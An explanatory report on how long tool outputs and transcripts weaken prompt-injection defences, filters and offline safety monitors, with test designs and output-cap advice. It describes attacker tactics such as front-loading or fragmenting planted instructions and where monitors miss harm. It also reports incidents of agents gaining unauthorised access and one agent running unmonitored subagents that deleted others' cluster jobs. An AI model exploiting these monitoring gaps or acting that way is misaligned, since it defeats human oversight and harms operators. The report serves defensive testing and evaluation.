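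Length had a larger effect on some defences. One common defence warns the model before the text not to follow instructions in it. Attack success with this warning rose from 43% on short passages to 81% on long ones, which Phan and colleagues attribute to dilution. Repeating the user's question after the text held up better, as the table shows. But it also weakened against an attacker who planted two passages written to match the document's topic, with attack success on Llama 3.1 70B rising from 16% to 40%.

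*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with academic papers. Llama 3.1 8B had to review a paper that contained a planted demand for a high score. It received only the abstract, the abstract plus two sections, or the whole paper. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92%, 93% and 98% of cases, respectively.

Two defences did well on the abstract but much worse on the whole paper. PromptLocate, which finds and removes planted text, let through 13% of attacks on the abstract and 45% on the whole paper. MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the same Llama model with extra training to ignore planted instructions, let through 0% and 78%. However, these whole-paper figures are identical to the benchmark's averages over four tasks, and a separate table gives 56% and 100% for paper review alone. Both sets of figures show an increase, but its exact size is uncertain.

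The results of the two experiments are consistent. The undefended models already followed most planted instructions in short text, so extra length could not raise their attack success rates much, whereas MetaSecAlign's rate started at zero and could rise a lot. The leading models of 2026 also have low attack success rates, partly because they are trained against injection, so they may resemble MetaSecAlign more than plain Llama. If so, a low rate on short tool outputs is weak evidence of a low rate on long ones.

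The position of the planted text also matters, and text in the middle of a document can still be dangerous. In code review, Liu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 53% with the instruction in the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. The other tasks showed smaller differences or none.

The repeated instruction is also less dependable than the table suggests. In the paper-review test it made little difference, with attack success between 90% and 96% at all three lengths. In an agent benchmark with short tool replies, Phan and colleagues found that it cut attack success from 97% to 12% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 99% to 34% on Qwen3. But in about 22% of those runs the agent stopped producing tool calls in the required format. An operator who adds a reminder after each tool output should check that the agent still works.

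Little evidence isolates the effect of length, especially for agents. Both experiments used single documents and open models, and 5,400 tokens is only about a fifth of SWE-agent's default output cap. Older agent benchmarks don't supply the missing evidence. AgentDojo, from 2024, tests agents on multi-step tasks with planted text in the tool outputs, but Liu and colleagues report that inputs in such benchmarks are usually tens to a few hundred tokens long. They measured 0% attack success against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, but the same defence failed in most of their own long documents.

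### Filters on long inputs

Many injection filters are small classifiers that can't process a long tool output in one pass. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) covers 14 of them. Ten have a window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024 and three have 2,048. When run as documented, ten of the 14 discard any text beyond their window. If a filter reads only the first 512 tokens of a 25,000-token output, it checks about 2% of the text, and the other 98% reaches the agent unchecked.

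The alternative is to split the output into pieces and flag the whole output if any piece looks suspicious. This checks all of the text, but the chance of a false alarm grows with output length, as exposure does. A 25,000-token output splits into 49 pieces of up to 512 tokens. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and these errors are independent, it flags $1 - 0.99^{49}$, or 39%, of harmless outputs of that length.

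*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a filter that slides a small window along a document, using 500 clean and 500 poisoned emails at each of seven lengths. When the filter was set to catch every attack, its false alarm rate was 0.2% at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000 words. When it was set to raise no false alarms, it still caught at least 95% of attacks at every length. Longer documents therefore mainly made the last few attacks harder to catch, and an operator who tunes the threshold on short text will either miss those attacks or raise far more false alarms than expected.

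Other filters fail more completely. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors on inputs of thousands of tokens. Meta's Prompt Guard never flagged a clean text but missed between 50% and 99% of attacks, depending on the dataset. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every input, whether or not it contained an attack. Liu and colleagues found similar extremes and tried splitting the text into pieces. Smaller pieces led to fewer misses but more false alarms, and no piece size gave a good balance for any of the detectors.

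Two newer filters remove suspect text instead of flagging it. Geng and colleagues feed the input to a small model and tell it to follow any instructions in it. The model stops after one token, so it can't do any harm. The filter then deletes the parts of the input that drew the model's attention while it wrote that token. An instruction that models readily obey is therefore easy to find. The filter cut attack success to between 0% and 4% across six datasets, removed less than one token on average from clean inputs, and took about 1.8 seconds per input. Performance fell more on code completion than on the other tasks, probably because the filter sometimes deletes a few harmless tokens.

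The filter by Phan and colleagues splits the text into short passages and, without checking for attacks, keeps those that are close to the user's question and to one another, up to 40 for a long document. Attack success on long text was at most 3.3% for each of the five styles, but the attacker with two on-topic passages reached 23%, up from 5% on short text. The method also assumes ordinary prose, and much of what tools return is code, tables and JSON, which may not split cleanly. The filter could also remove entries from a list that the agent needs in full.

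A large language model can avoid the window problem by reading the whole output at once. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a Google classifier of this kind, which asks a model whether the prompt contains an injection and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". But such a classifier also reads the attacker's text, which may mislead it.

### Rates for recent models

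The best published attack success rates are now very low. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a rate of 0% for browser agents across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on prompt injection in the latest card, which anyone running that model can consult.

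Injection success rates vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that, in the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 80% within ten attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. The exposure formula makes the same mistaken assumption of independence, since it treats the 500th planted instruction as no less likely to work than the first.

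The success rate of injected text also depends on the task. In tests by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 followed planted text in 0% to 13% of cases on five reading tasks, but in 68% of cases on code completion. In the long documents used by Liu and colleagues, planted text attributed to someone in authority produced the attacker's intended result 61% of the time with GPT-5.6, compared with 8% when there was no planted text. Many of those attacks were meant to change a judgement the model had to make anyway, such as a rating or a hiring decision, and a model that refuses to send files to a stranger may still accept a false claim about a job applicant.

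VentureBeat says the February card breaks down its rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, but doesn't mention output length. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a vendor's headline rate applies to agents that read long outputs.

### A test for a particular agent

For a single planted instruction, the chance of harm is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reaches the agent}) \times P(\text{filter misses it}) \times P(\text{agent follows it})$$

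An injected instruction causes harm only if the harness passes it on, the filter then misses it and the agent follows it. Output length can change the probability of each step separately. Suppose the harness passes on a 5,000-token output in full, the filter misses 10% of planted instructions and the agent follows 5% of those. The chance of harm is 0.5%. At 50,000 tokens, a 25,000-token cap might stop half of the planted instructions, but if the filter now misses 60% of the rest and the agent still follows 5% of those it sees, the chance of harm rises to 1.5%. A test that recorded only successful attacks would show the increase but not that the filter caused it.

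The file listing from the earlier test of standing rules can serve here too, with some changes:

1. Run the agent in an isolated environment with dummy tools. The planted instruction should ask for something harmless that is easy to recognise in the log, such as a call to a tool the task never needs.
2. Put the same instruction at the same relative position in each size of listing. Include clean versions of every output, which give the filter's false alarm rate and show how often the agent calls the dummy tool by itself.
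3. Record whether the instruction reached the agent's context, whether the filter flagged it, whether the agent followed it and whether the agent finished the user's task.
4. Repeat the runs with the filter switched off. Otherwise the agent only sees the instructions that the filter misses, which may be unusually easy or hard to resist.
5. At the largest size, vary the instruction's position and style. Include at least one style that someone has adapted to the defences in use.

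Twenty runs per condition, as in Rashidi's study, are too few for a model that rarely follows planted text. If the model never follows it in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 runs with no successful injection. Testing two output sizes thoroughly is better than testing six with 20 runs each.

### What an output cap can change

A cap reduces exposure by keeping some outside text away from the agent. If a search returns 500 comments of 100 tokens each, a cap of 25,000 tokens lets through 250 of them. At $p$ = 0.1%, the chance of meeting a planted instruction falls from 39% to 22%. Lowering it to 1% would take a cap of 1,000 tokens, or ten comments, which is too little for many tasks. The reduction disappears if the agent asks for the remaining comments page by page, because it then reads all 500.

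A lower cap also gives the filter fewer pieces to check and fewer chances of a false alarm. This helps only if the filter reads everything the agent reads. Even with a cap of 5,000 tokens, a filter that reads only 512 leaves about 90% of a full-length output unchecked.

Attackers can adapt to a cap more easily than operators can lower it. Truncation usually keeps the beginning of an output, so an attacker who writes a web page or an email can put the instruction first. An attacker can also split an instruction into fragments. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tests this method on agents, including with fragments in separate tool outputs. Text that gets through may also affect a later summary. A planted instruction doesn't need much space. The longest one that Liu and colleagues print for their paper-review task has about 130 words, or under 200 tokens, so even a cap of 1,000 tokens would leave room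 for five instructions of that length.

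## Testing whether a monitor still catches harm in long transcripts

An offline monitor reads the transcript after the run, so it cannot stop a harmful action, but it can alert people in time to limit the damage. To find out whether it misses more harm in long transcripts, an operator can test it on short and long transcripts that contain the same harmful action. The operator also has to count how often the monitor flags harmless transcripts.

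### From transcript to human reviewer

For each transcript, the monitor returns either a true-or-false verdict or a suspicion score. With a score, the operator chooses a threshold and flags every transcript that scores above it. A verdict has no threshold to adjust, so the operator has to reword the prompt to make the monitor stricter or more lenient.

At companies that monitor their own internal agents, human reviewers read flagged transcripts, judge whether the behaviour is concerning and decide on a response, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

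People can review only a small fraction of the transcripts that such monitors flag. According to Anthropic figures compiled in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors therefore cover 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and reviewers read about one in 2,000 of those flagged. A second automated stage removes false alarms before anything reaches a person, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report. A monitor can therefore flag a harmful transcript that no reviewer sees.

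### Two error rates, reported together

Suppose an operator has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The table compares five possible monitors.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flags 2% at random | 2% | 2% | 2 | 1,998 | 0.1% |
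| Monitor A | 90% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Monitor B | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |

The first monitor catches every harmful transcript and the last raises no false alarms, but both are useless. Monitors A and B detect harm equally well, but reviewers have to read about 23 of A's flags to find one harmful transcript and only about two of B's. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at 50 reviews a week, a backlog of 5,000 flags could take years to clear.

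Some monitors flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked language models whether an AI service had shown one customer's data to another. In these sessions a leak looked exactly like a correct answer, so the only right response was that there was no way to tell. The models gave that response 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. Sonnet 4 would look like the far better monitor if only its detection rate were measured, although neither model had the information to distinguish leaks from clean sessions.

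Researchers often combine the two rates into one number. Xu uses balanced accuracy:

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D + (1 - F)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything and one that flags nothing both score 50%, so useless monitors are easy to spot from the score. But a monitor with 90% detection and 20% false alarms scores 85%, the same as one with 70% detection and no false alarms, even though an operator with few reviewers could use only the second.

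Transcript length can change either the detection rate or the false alarm rate. If detection rises from 80% to 95% in longer transcripts, the monitor may be flagging more transcripts overall, including harmless ones. A threshold that works on short transcripts can also fail on long ones. *Paranoid Monitors* found that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones.

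### Misses in padded transcripts

In *Classifier context rot*, Martin and Roger used two test sets to measure the effect of transcript length directly. Earlier benchmarks for agent monitors rarely included transcripts above 100,000 tokens, though many that coding agents produce are far longer.

The first starts with a harmless transcript of one author's work with Claude Code. The researchers added a harmful command to one of the agent's command-line calls. The command either sends the user's data to a web address or downloads and runs a script. Both attacks are obvious, so the monitor only has to notice the command.

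The second set uses MonitorBench transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, which is a subtler harm. The researchers added harmless Claude Code transcripts either before each one or both before and after it.

The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several levels of reasoning effort. Their prompt resembled the one Anthropic uses for its offline monitoring. It named categories such as sabotage, deception and weakened security, and described legitimate activities the monitor should not flag. The researchers adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the false alarm rate more precisely than that, so one model's rate might have been 0.2% and another's 1.9%. Comparisons of the same model at different transcript lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

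When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before the MonitorBench transcripts, the three monitors missed the harm 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. Each monitor also missed some of the obvious commands in the long transcripts and did much worse on them than in short ones.

The range from 2 to 30 is a poor guide to which monitor is best, because the possible increase depends on how often a monitor misses harm in short transcripts. If it misses 40% of them, its miss rate can grow at most 2.5 times, to 100%. A thirtyfold increase is possible only if it misses no more than 3.3%. The monitor with the largest ratio may therefore have been nearly perfect on short transcripts, and it could still be the most accurate on long ones.

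Harm in the middle of a transcript was the hardest to detect, especially for a monitor without extended reasoning. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, that monitor's detection rate fell to 5%. If its false alarm rate was close to 2%, it did only slightly better than flagging transcripts at random. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but by much less.

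Chroma's retrieval test found no drop in performance for information in the middle of the input. This may be because its models had a specific question to answer, whereas a monitor is given only general categories of harm and has to detect an example of one.

The test has some limits. The padding came from separate sessions, so the padded transcripts change subject in a way that real runs may not, which could make the harm easier or harder to notice. Each harmful act took up only a short stretch of text, so the test did not cover harm that consists of many small steps across a run, which may be harder to detect. The padding also consisted of whole coding sessions, so the results do not show how much of the decline tool output alone would cause.

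### Four remedies and how far they go

More reasoning usually raised detection. However, a larger reasoning budget did not improve GPT-5.4's detection on the MonitorBench transcripts with padding in front, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget it was given. An operator who raises the budget should therefore check how many reasoning tokens the monitor writes.

Martin and Roger had noticed that monitors could identify the obvious commands if the transcript ended right after them, so they tried an easy addition: a note after every tool call reminding the monitor to look for malicious actions. This improved detection of the obvious commands but did not help with the firewall transcripts when they had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A reminder may refocus the monitor on its task, but the monitor still has to recognise that a plausible-looking change is harmful.

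A third remedy is to have the monitor check the transcript several times during the run. Each check covers everything up to the current action, so it keeps all the earlier context, unlike splitting the transcript into chunks. A harmful action is at or near the end of the text in at least one check. More frequent checks improved detection, but they may not make monitors as accurate as they are on short transcripts. In the test that put 800,000 tokens before the harmful part, that part was already at the end, and the monitors still missed it more often than in short transcripts.

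Repeated checks also cost more. If a monitor makes $k$ evenly spaced checks on a transcript of $L$ tokens, it reads

$$\frac{L}{k} + \frac{2L}{k} + \dots + L = \frac{L(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. For a transcript of 500,000 tokens, ten checks come to 2.75 million tokens. Checking after each of 500 actions comes to about 125 million, before any saving from caching.

Each check also adds another chance of a false alarm, as with injection filters that read an output in pieces. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless transcripts, ten independent checks would together flag 18%. The real figure should be lower because the checks read much of the same text and will often make the same mistake. The operator has to measure the false alarm rate for the whole series of checks, since the rate for a single check does not show how many transcripts end up with reviewers.

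Anthropic reduces the cost of monitoring by sampling. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that one of its monitors reads 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses, each with the prompt that preceded it. Since the harness resends the conversation on every call, a later sample can include an earlier action. If the sampling is independent and the harness has removed nothing from the conversation, the monitor has a 25% chance of seeing the last impactful call in a run, but a 94% chance of seeing one followed by nine more. Compaction would lower the second figure, because an action that is no longer in the prompt cannot appear in a later sample.

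Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, gave the weakest results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens in two ways:

- With real transcripts that contained artificial one-line attacks, the model improved greatly on the very similar test with inserted commands. It showed no statistically significant gain on the padded firewall transcripts.
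- With invented records, such as a log of company spending and a policy on who must approve what, the model improved slightly on the inserted commands and got worse on the firewall transcripts. A wider variety of logs did not help.

Martin and Roger suspect that the first kind of training mainly taught the model to notice commands that look out of place. They consider neither dataset good enough for a real monitor, though they think better training could still help. The result also matters for how operators design tests, because a monitor tuned on inserted commands can pass a test that uses inserted commands and still miss other harm.

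### Length affects some monitors much more than others

Xu's study separates what a transcript makes possible from what a monitor achieves. No monitor that reads one transcript can exceed

$$BA \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,TV$$

$TV$, the total variation distance, measures how different harmful transcripts are from harmless ones. If every transcript is as common in the harmful group as in the harmless group, $TV$ is 0 and the best possible score is 50%. If no transcript could appear in both groups, $TV$ is 1 and a perfect monitor is possible.

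Adding harmless text to every transcript, chosen in the same way for harmful and harmless ones, removes no evidence, so $TV$ and the limit do not change. The decline that Martin and Roger measured therefore comes from monitors making worse use of the evidence. Truncating a transcript can never raise the limit, and it lowers the limit if the cut removes evidence. Truncation therefore improves monitoring only if the monitor gains more from having less to read than it loses from the missing evidence.

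Monitors can also fail to use evidence in short transcripts. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked detail had the wrong type, for example a blood group where an address belonged. A 20-line program caught every leak, but nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy. When Xu told seven of them to check whether the value had the right type, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. An operator whose monitor does badly should therefore try a more specific prompt on short transcripts before concluding that length is the problem.

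To test the effect of length, Xu used simulated agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, in which the agent stated a customer's personal detail about halfway through. One transcript was not enough to tell whether the detail belonged to the right customer, so the monitor also received a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed. The monitor's rule was to block the session if the stated detail differed between the two runs.

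As sessions got longer, five of the seven monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns. They were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, but no single monitor followed that curve.

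With only one transcript, the monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. They could not do the task at any length, but their steady scores could be mistaken for robustness to length. A flat result is reassuring only if the monitor did well on the short transcripts.

The explicit rule may also have limited the monitors' loss of accuracy in longer sessions. Between single-turn and 16-turn sessions, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.3% with the rule and from 65.8% to 55.9% without it. The study used only older models and artificial sessions, and comparing one stated value is simpler than looking for any kind of harm in a coding run. The study supports testing each monitor at the lengths it will read but does not show that most monitors are safe at 500,000 tokens.

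### Why longer runs can be harder or easier to judge

In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control its written reasoning. A monitor generally judged the model's hidden side tasks more accurately in longer runs, which suggests that concealment becomes harder to sustain.

This result is compatible with the other two because each study made its transcripts longer in a different way.

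| Study | What made the transcript longer | Evidence of harm | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Added harmless coding work | Stayed the same | All three models missed more |
| Xu | More turns around one stated detail | Stayed the same | Two of seven declined sharply |
| Yong and colleagues | Tasks that took the agent more steps | Probably grew | Accuracy generally rose |

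Detection can fall or rise as transcripts get longer. Suppose a transcript contains $k$ separate signs of harm, and the monitor notices each with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then detects the harm with probability $1 - (1 - q)^k$. With one sign, if harmless padding lowers $q$ from 50% to 20%, detection also falls from 50% to 20%. But if the transcript is longer because the harmful task took more steps and left five signs, detection is 67% even at $q$ = 20%.

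Long tool output is usually closer to padding than to evidence of harm. A 50,000-token test log contains far more text than a 1,000-token log, but often no more evidence of what the agent did wrong. Some output does add evidence, such as a list of job owners that shows the agent deleted somebody else's job.

Transcript length may partly explain why five monitors stayed stable in Xu's study while all three declined in Martin and Roger's. A session of 64 short turns is probably much shorter than 800,000 tokens, so some of the five might also decline at the longer length.

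### Measuring the effect on a particular monitor

The most useful comparison varies the amount of text around the same harmful transcripts. An operator might take 100 short transcripts with known harm and extend each to 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens, or to the length of the longest transcripts its own agents produce. The padding should come from harmless work on similar tasks, ideally from the same project. Some of the harm should be obvious and some should look like ordinary work, because Martin and Roger's reminders helped with only one kind.

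The harmless transcripts must also contain joined sessions, or a monitor could learn to flag the join. Xu found a similar flaw in an early version of the leak test. Two leading language models had approved all 40 scenarios, but a simple count showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by picking the larger value. When Xu removed the flaw, three of the original findings no longer held. Operators should check for such patterns with a program, for example by comparing the lengths, dates and file names in harmful and harmless transcripts.

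As in injection tests, confirming a low rate takes many runs. Ruling out a false alarm rate above 2% takes about 190 harmless transcripts with no false alarms, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,800. The stricter limit matters at Anthropic's volume, where a 2% rate would mean 1 to 2 million false alarms a week. A monitor set to meet that limit may also detect less harm than the same model did at just under 2%, so a published detection rate can't be assumed to hold at a stricter setting.

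Long transcripts make this test expensive. A hundred transcripts of 800,000 tokens each use 80 million input tokens for every setting of the monitor. It is cheaper to start with only the shortest and longest versions, and to vary the length and the position of the harm further only if the results differ. For monitors that return a score, the threshold should stay the same at every length during the test, as it would in use. If false alarms rise with length, the operator can then check how many more harmful transcripts the monitor would miss with a higher threshold for long ones.

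### What companies disclose about their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kinds of harm a misaligned model might cause. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders could not judge from public information how effective either company's monitoring was overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence of effectiveness if employees notice only the obvious cases.

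GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones. This implies that their transcripts should be of realistic length, although none of the five recommendations mentions length. If a company's agents often produce transcripts of 500,000 tokens, a detection rate measured on attacks of 20,000 tokens does not show how well the monitor works in practice.

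The recommendations correspond to the stages that a harmful transcript has to pass:

$$P(\text{escalated}) = c \times d \times s \times r$$

Here $c$ is the share of transcripts the monitor reads, $d$ is its detection rate, $s$ is the share of correct flags that survive later filters, and $r$ is the share of those that reviewers escalate. With $c$ = 50%, $d$ = 90%, $s$ = 80% and $r$ = 90%, reviewers escalate 32% of harmful transcripts. If transcript length halves $d$, that share falls to 16%. A company that publishes only $d$ leaves out the other three rates. Even a test of every stage may overestimate the share escalated, because reviewers and models behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

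Some disclosures cover less testing than they first appear to. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to say that the adversarial testing covered one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system.

Coverage can matter more than accuracy on long transcripts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors read only 0.2% of internal traffic that uses tools outside the common harnesses. At that rate, the example above gives a 0.13% chance that people act on a harmful transcript, and perfect detection would raise that chance only to 0.14%. The commentary says that all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk occurred in this traffic.

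Searches after an incident can have the same gap. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 cybersecurity test transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems and found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and a later scan of that set found a fourth.

In another case in the August commentary, an agent started subagents that ran unmonitored and without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic found out from the deletion itself. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

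## Setting a cap on each tool result

An output cap affects only runs where a tool returns more than the limit. To choose a cap, an operator needs to know how large each tool's outputs are, what the cap would remove, and whether the agent can retrieve the missing part.

### Measuring outputs before the cut

The harness should record the size of every output before shortening it. If it records sizes only after applying a 25,000-token cap, a reply of 30,000 tokens looks the same as one of 500,000. According to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026), an operator can attach a script to Codex, called a hook, that receives an external tool's full reply before the cap applies. The script can count the tokens and log the total with the tool's name.

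The median gives the size of a tool's typical output, and the 90th and 99th percentiles show where the largest 10% and 1% of outputs begin. An average alone can mislead, because a few huge outputs can raise it far above the typical size. Estimating the 99th percentile takes at least several hundred calls, because with only 50 it is roughly the largest output so far.

Two published measurements have similar medians but very different extremes. Kumar measured tool outputs in 600 coding runs, 150 for each pairing of a harness (SWE-agent or OpenHands) with one of two open models. On September 11, 2025, Microsoft published a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. For the survey, GPT-4.1 planned at least one test call for each tool.

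| | Kumar's coding runs | Microsoft's survey |
|---|---|---|
| What the sizes describe | 56,164 single outputs | Average output of each of 1,312 tools |
| Median | 118 to 286 tokens, depending on harness and model | 98 tokens |
| 90th percentile | 749 to 1,258 tokens | – |
| Mean | About 450 tokens | 4,431 tokens |
| Largest | 12,854 to 33,494 tokens, depending on harness and model | 557,766 tokens |

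If every tool in the survey ran once, the 16 that return more than 128,000 tokens would produce at least 43% of all the text. Each of those 16 would overflow a 128,000-token window with a single call, and Microsoft counts another 88 that would do so within ten calls. No tool would overflow a million-token window with one call, but 19 would within ten.

Kumar attributes the small outputs in coding runs to the design of the tools, which show one region of a file or run one test. SWE-agent's cap is about a hundred times the median output, so it affects only rare, very large outputs. The largest outputs may be bigger than Kumar's data shows, because the dataset excludes runs that reached the turn limit or that the harness stopped early. A run in which an agent kept rereading a huge log until it ran out of turns would be missing. Microsoft's figures are limited because the survey could not fully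 test services that require a login, and because a model's test calls may not resemble real use.

### Cost is a weak reason for a low cap

In Kumar's data, the number of turns explains 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, and the average output size explains 4%. The 10% of runs with the most turns had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 for the 10% with the fewest. The longer runs cost about seven times as much, although their median output was half as large. This is partly because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Even so, if a cap makes the agent take extra turns to recover the output it lost, those turns can cancel the savings.

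A low cap would cut long logs and also the surrounding code that the editing tool returns after each change. Because of this code, edits produced 52% of the tool output in these runs. An edit returned 787 tokens on average, compared with 294 for reading a file or running a command. Kumar considers this code the least safe text to discard, because the agent is working on it.

The main reason for a cap is therefore the few very large outputs, which are also the most likely to make an agent follow its rules less reliably or to overwhelm a filter. An operator has five main ways to handle them.

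### Narrower queries and paging

An agent can reduce a tool's output by making a narrower request. Requesting one user's jobs instead of all jobs returns a shorter list and leaves out the near matches that distract a model. But the agent loses everything the query excludes, and a wrong query can return an empty list that looks like proof that nothing exists. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the text search in Claude Code before version 2.1.208 returned "No files found" when it had rejected the search pattern, even if the files contained the text.

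Paging splits a long result into parts and returns the next part only when the agent requests it, but agents often don't. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) found no request for a second part in any of its session logs. After a shortened result, the agent went straight to its next step. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* cites two other studies in which agents rarely requested the rest of a long result or looked up outputs that the harness had moved to storage.

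A second page of results can matter for safety when an agent is about to act on a record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 36 agents on requests where either one or two records matched the user's description. In some runs, the second match was on the next page. With an extra line in the prompt, six agents fetched that page in 65% to 100% of those runs. Sixteen others acted less often but fetched the page little or no more often. With the line, Llama 4 Maverick acted on a record in 24 of the 28 runs where it hadn't fetched the second match, and in none of the 52 where it had.

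With more reasoning, one agent in the study fetched the next page far more often: 8% of the time at low effort, 79% at medium and 95% at high. When two records matched, it acted in 95% of runs at low effort, 14% at medium and 3% at high. When only one matched, it still acted at least 96% of the time. An operator who relies on paging should therefore test it with the prompt and reasoning setting the agent will use.

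If the agent reads only the first page, the order of the results determines which ones it sees. *Agents Don't Paginate* recommends ranking the results so that the item the agent needs comes first. Ranking can't help if the search doesn't return that item, and in the study's file searches, the agent's own query returned it at most 55.8% of the time.

### Truncation at the start, middle or end

Truncation needs no extra model call, but the operator has to decide which part to keep. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes three options:

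- Keeping the start suits files whose headers or field names come first. It loses an error at the end of a log.
- Keeping the end suits build and test logs, where errors usually come last. It loses the command's settings and any earlier warning that explains the failure.
- Keeping both ends, the toolkit's default, loses the middle. In a log with several failures, the original error may be there, with only its consequences in the part that remains.

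No part of the output is best to keep in general. If a line is equally likely to be anywhere in an output of $n$ tokens, a cap of $L$ tokens keeps it with probability $L/n$, whichever part the harness keeps. A 10,000-token cap on a 60,000-token log would keep such a line one time in six. Keeping a particular part helps only if the operator knows where that tool puts important lines, so the setting should differ by tool.

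Truncating JSON also makes it invalid, so a program can't parse it. Cutting between complete records avoids this, but the agent still doesn't see the later records.

Errors need special care. Pydantic's toolkit exempts them from its limits, so the model always receives the full message. But the exemption covers only errors that the tool flags. Of the 5,983 unflagged results in Microsoft's survey, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) described an error. A harness that relies on the flag would treat those messages as ordinary output and might cut them.

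A truncated output can also be much smaller than the limit that triggers truncation. GitLab's *feat: add tool response truncation* (2025) shortens any output over 100 KiB to 5 KiB. An output of 99 KiB, about 25,000 tokens, would reach the agent whole, but one of 101 KiB would shrink to about 1,300 tokens. An operator who tests only outputs just below the limit would not see how the agent behaves after such a large cut.

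### Extraction and digests

Kate and colleagues found that code can extract the needed fields from a long reply, often more accurately than direct reading. But the agent loses every field the code doesn't extract. For example, a program that extracts only job names and start times would drop each job's owner.

A model can summarize free text that code can't easily parse, but its digest can also leave out the one unusual line or state something the output doesn't support. The model also reads any instructions planted in the output and may repeat them in words that look like the harness's own.

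Digests usually use a cheaper model. Kumar gives a condition for when one pays for itself:

$$T - j > \frac{p_{\text{in}}(1 + e) + p_{\text{out}}\,\sigma}{(1 - \sigma)\,p_{\text{cache}}}$$

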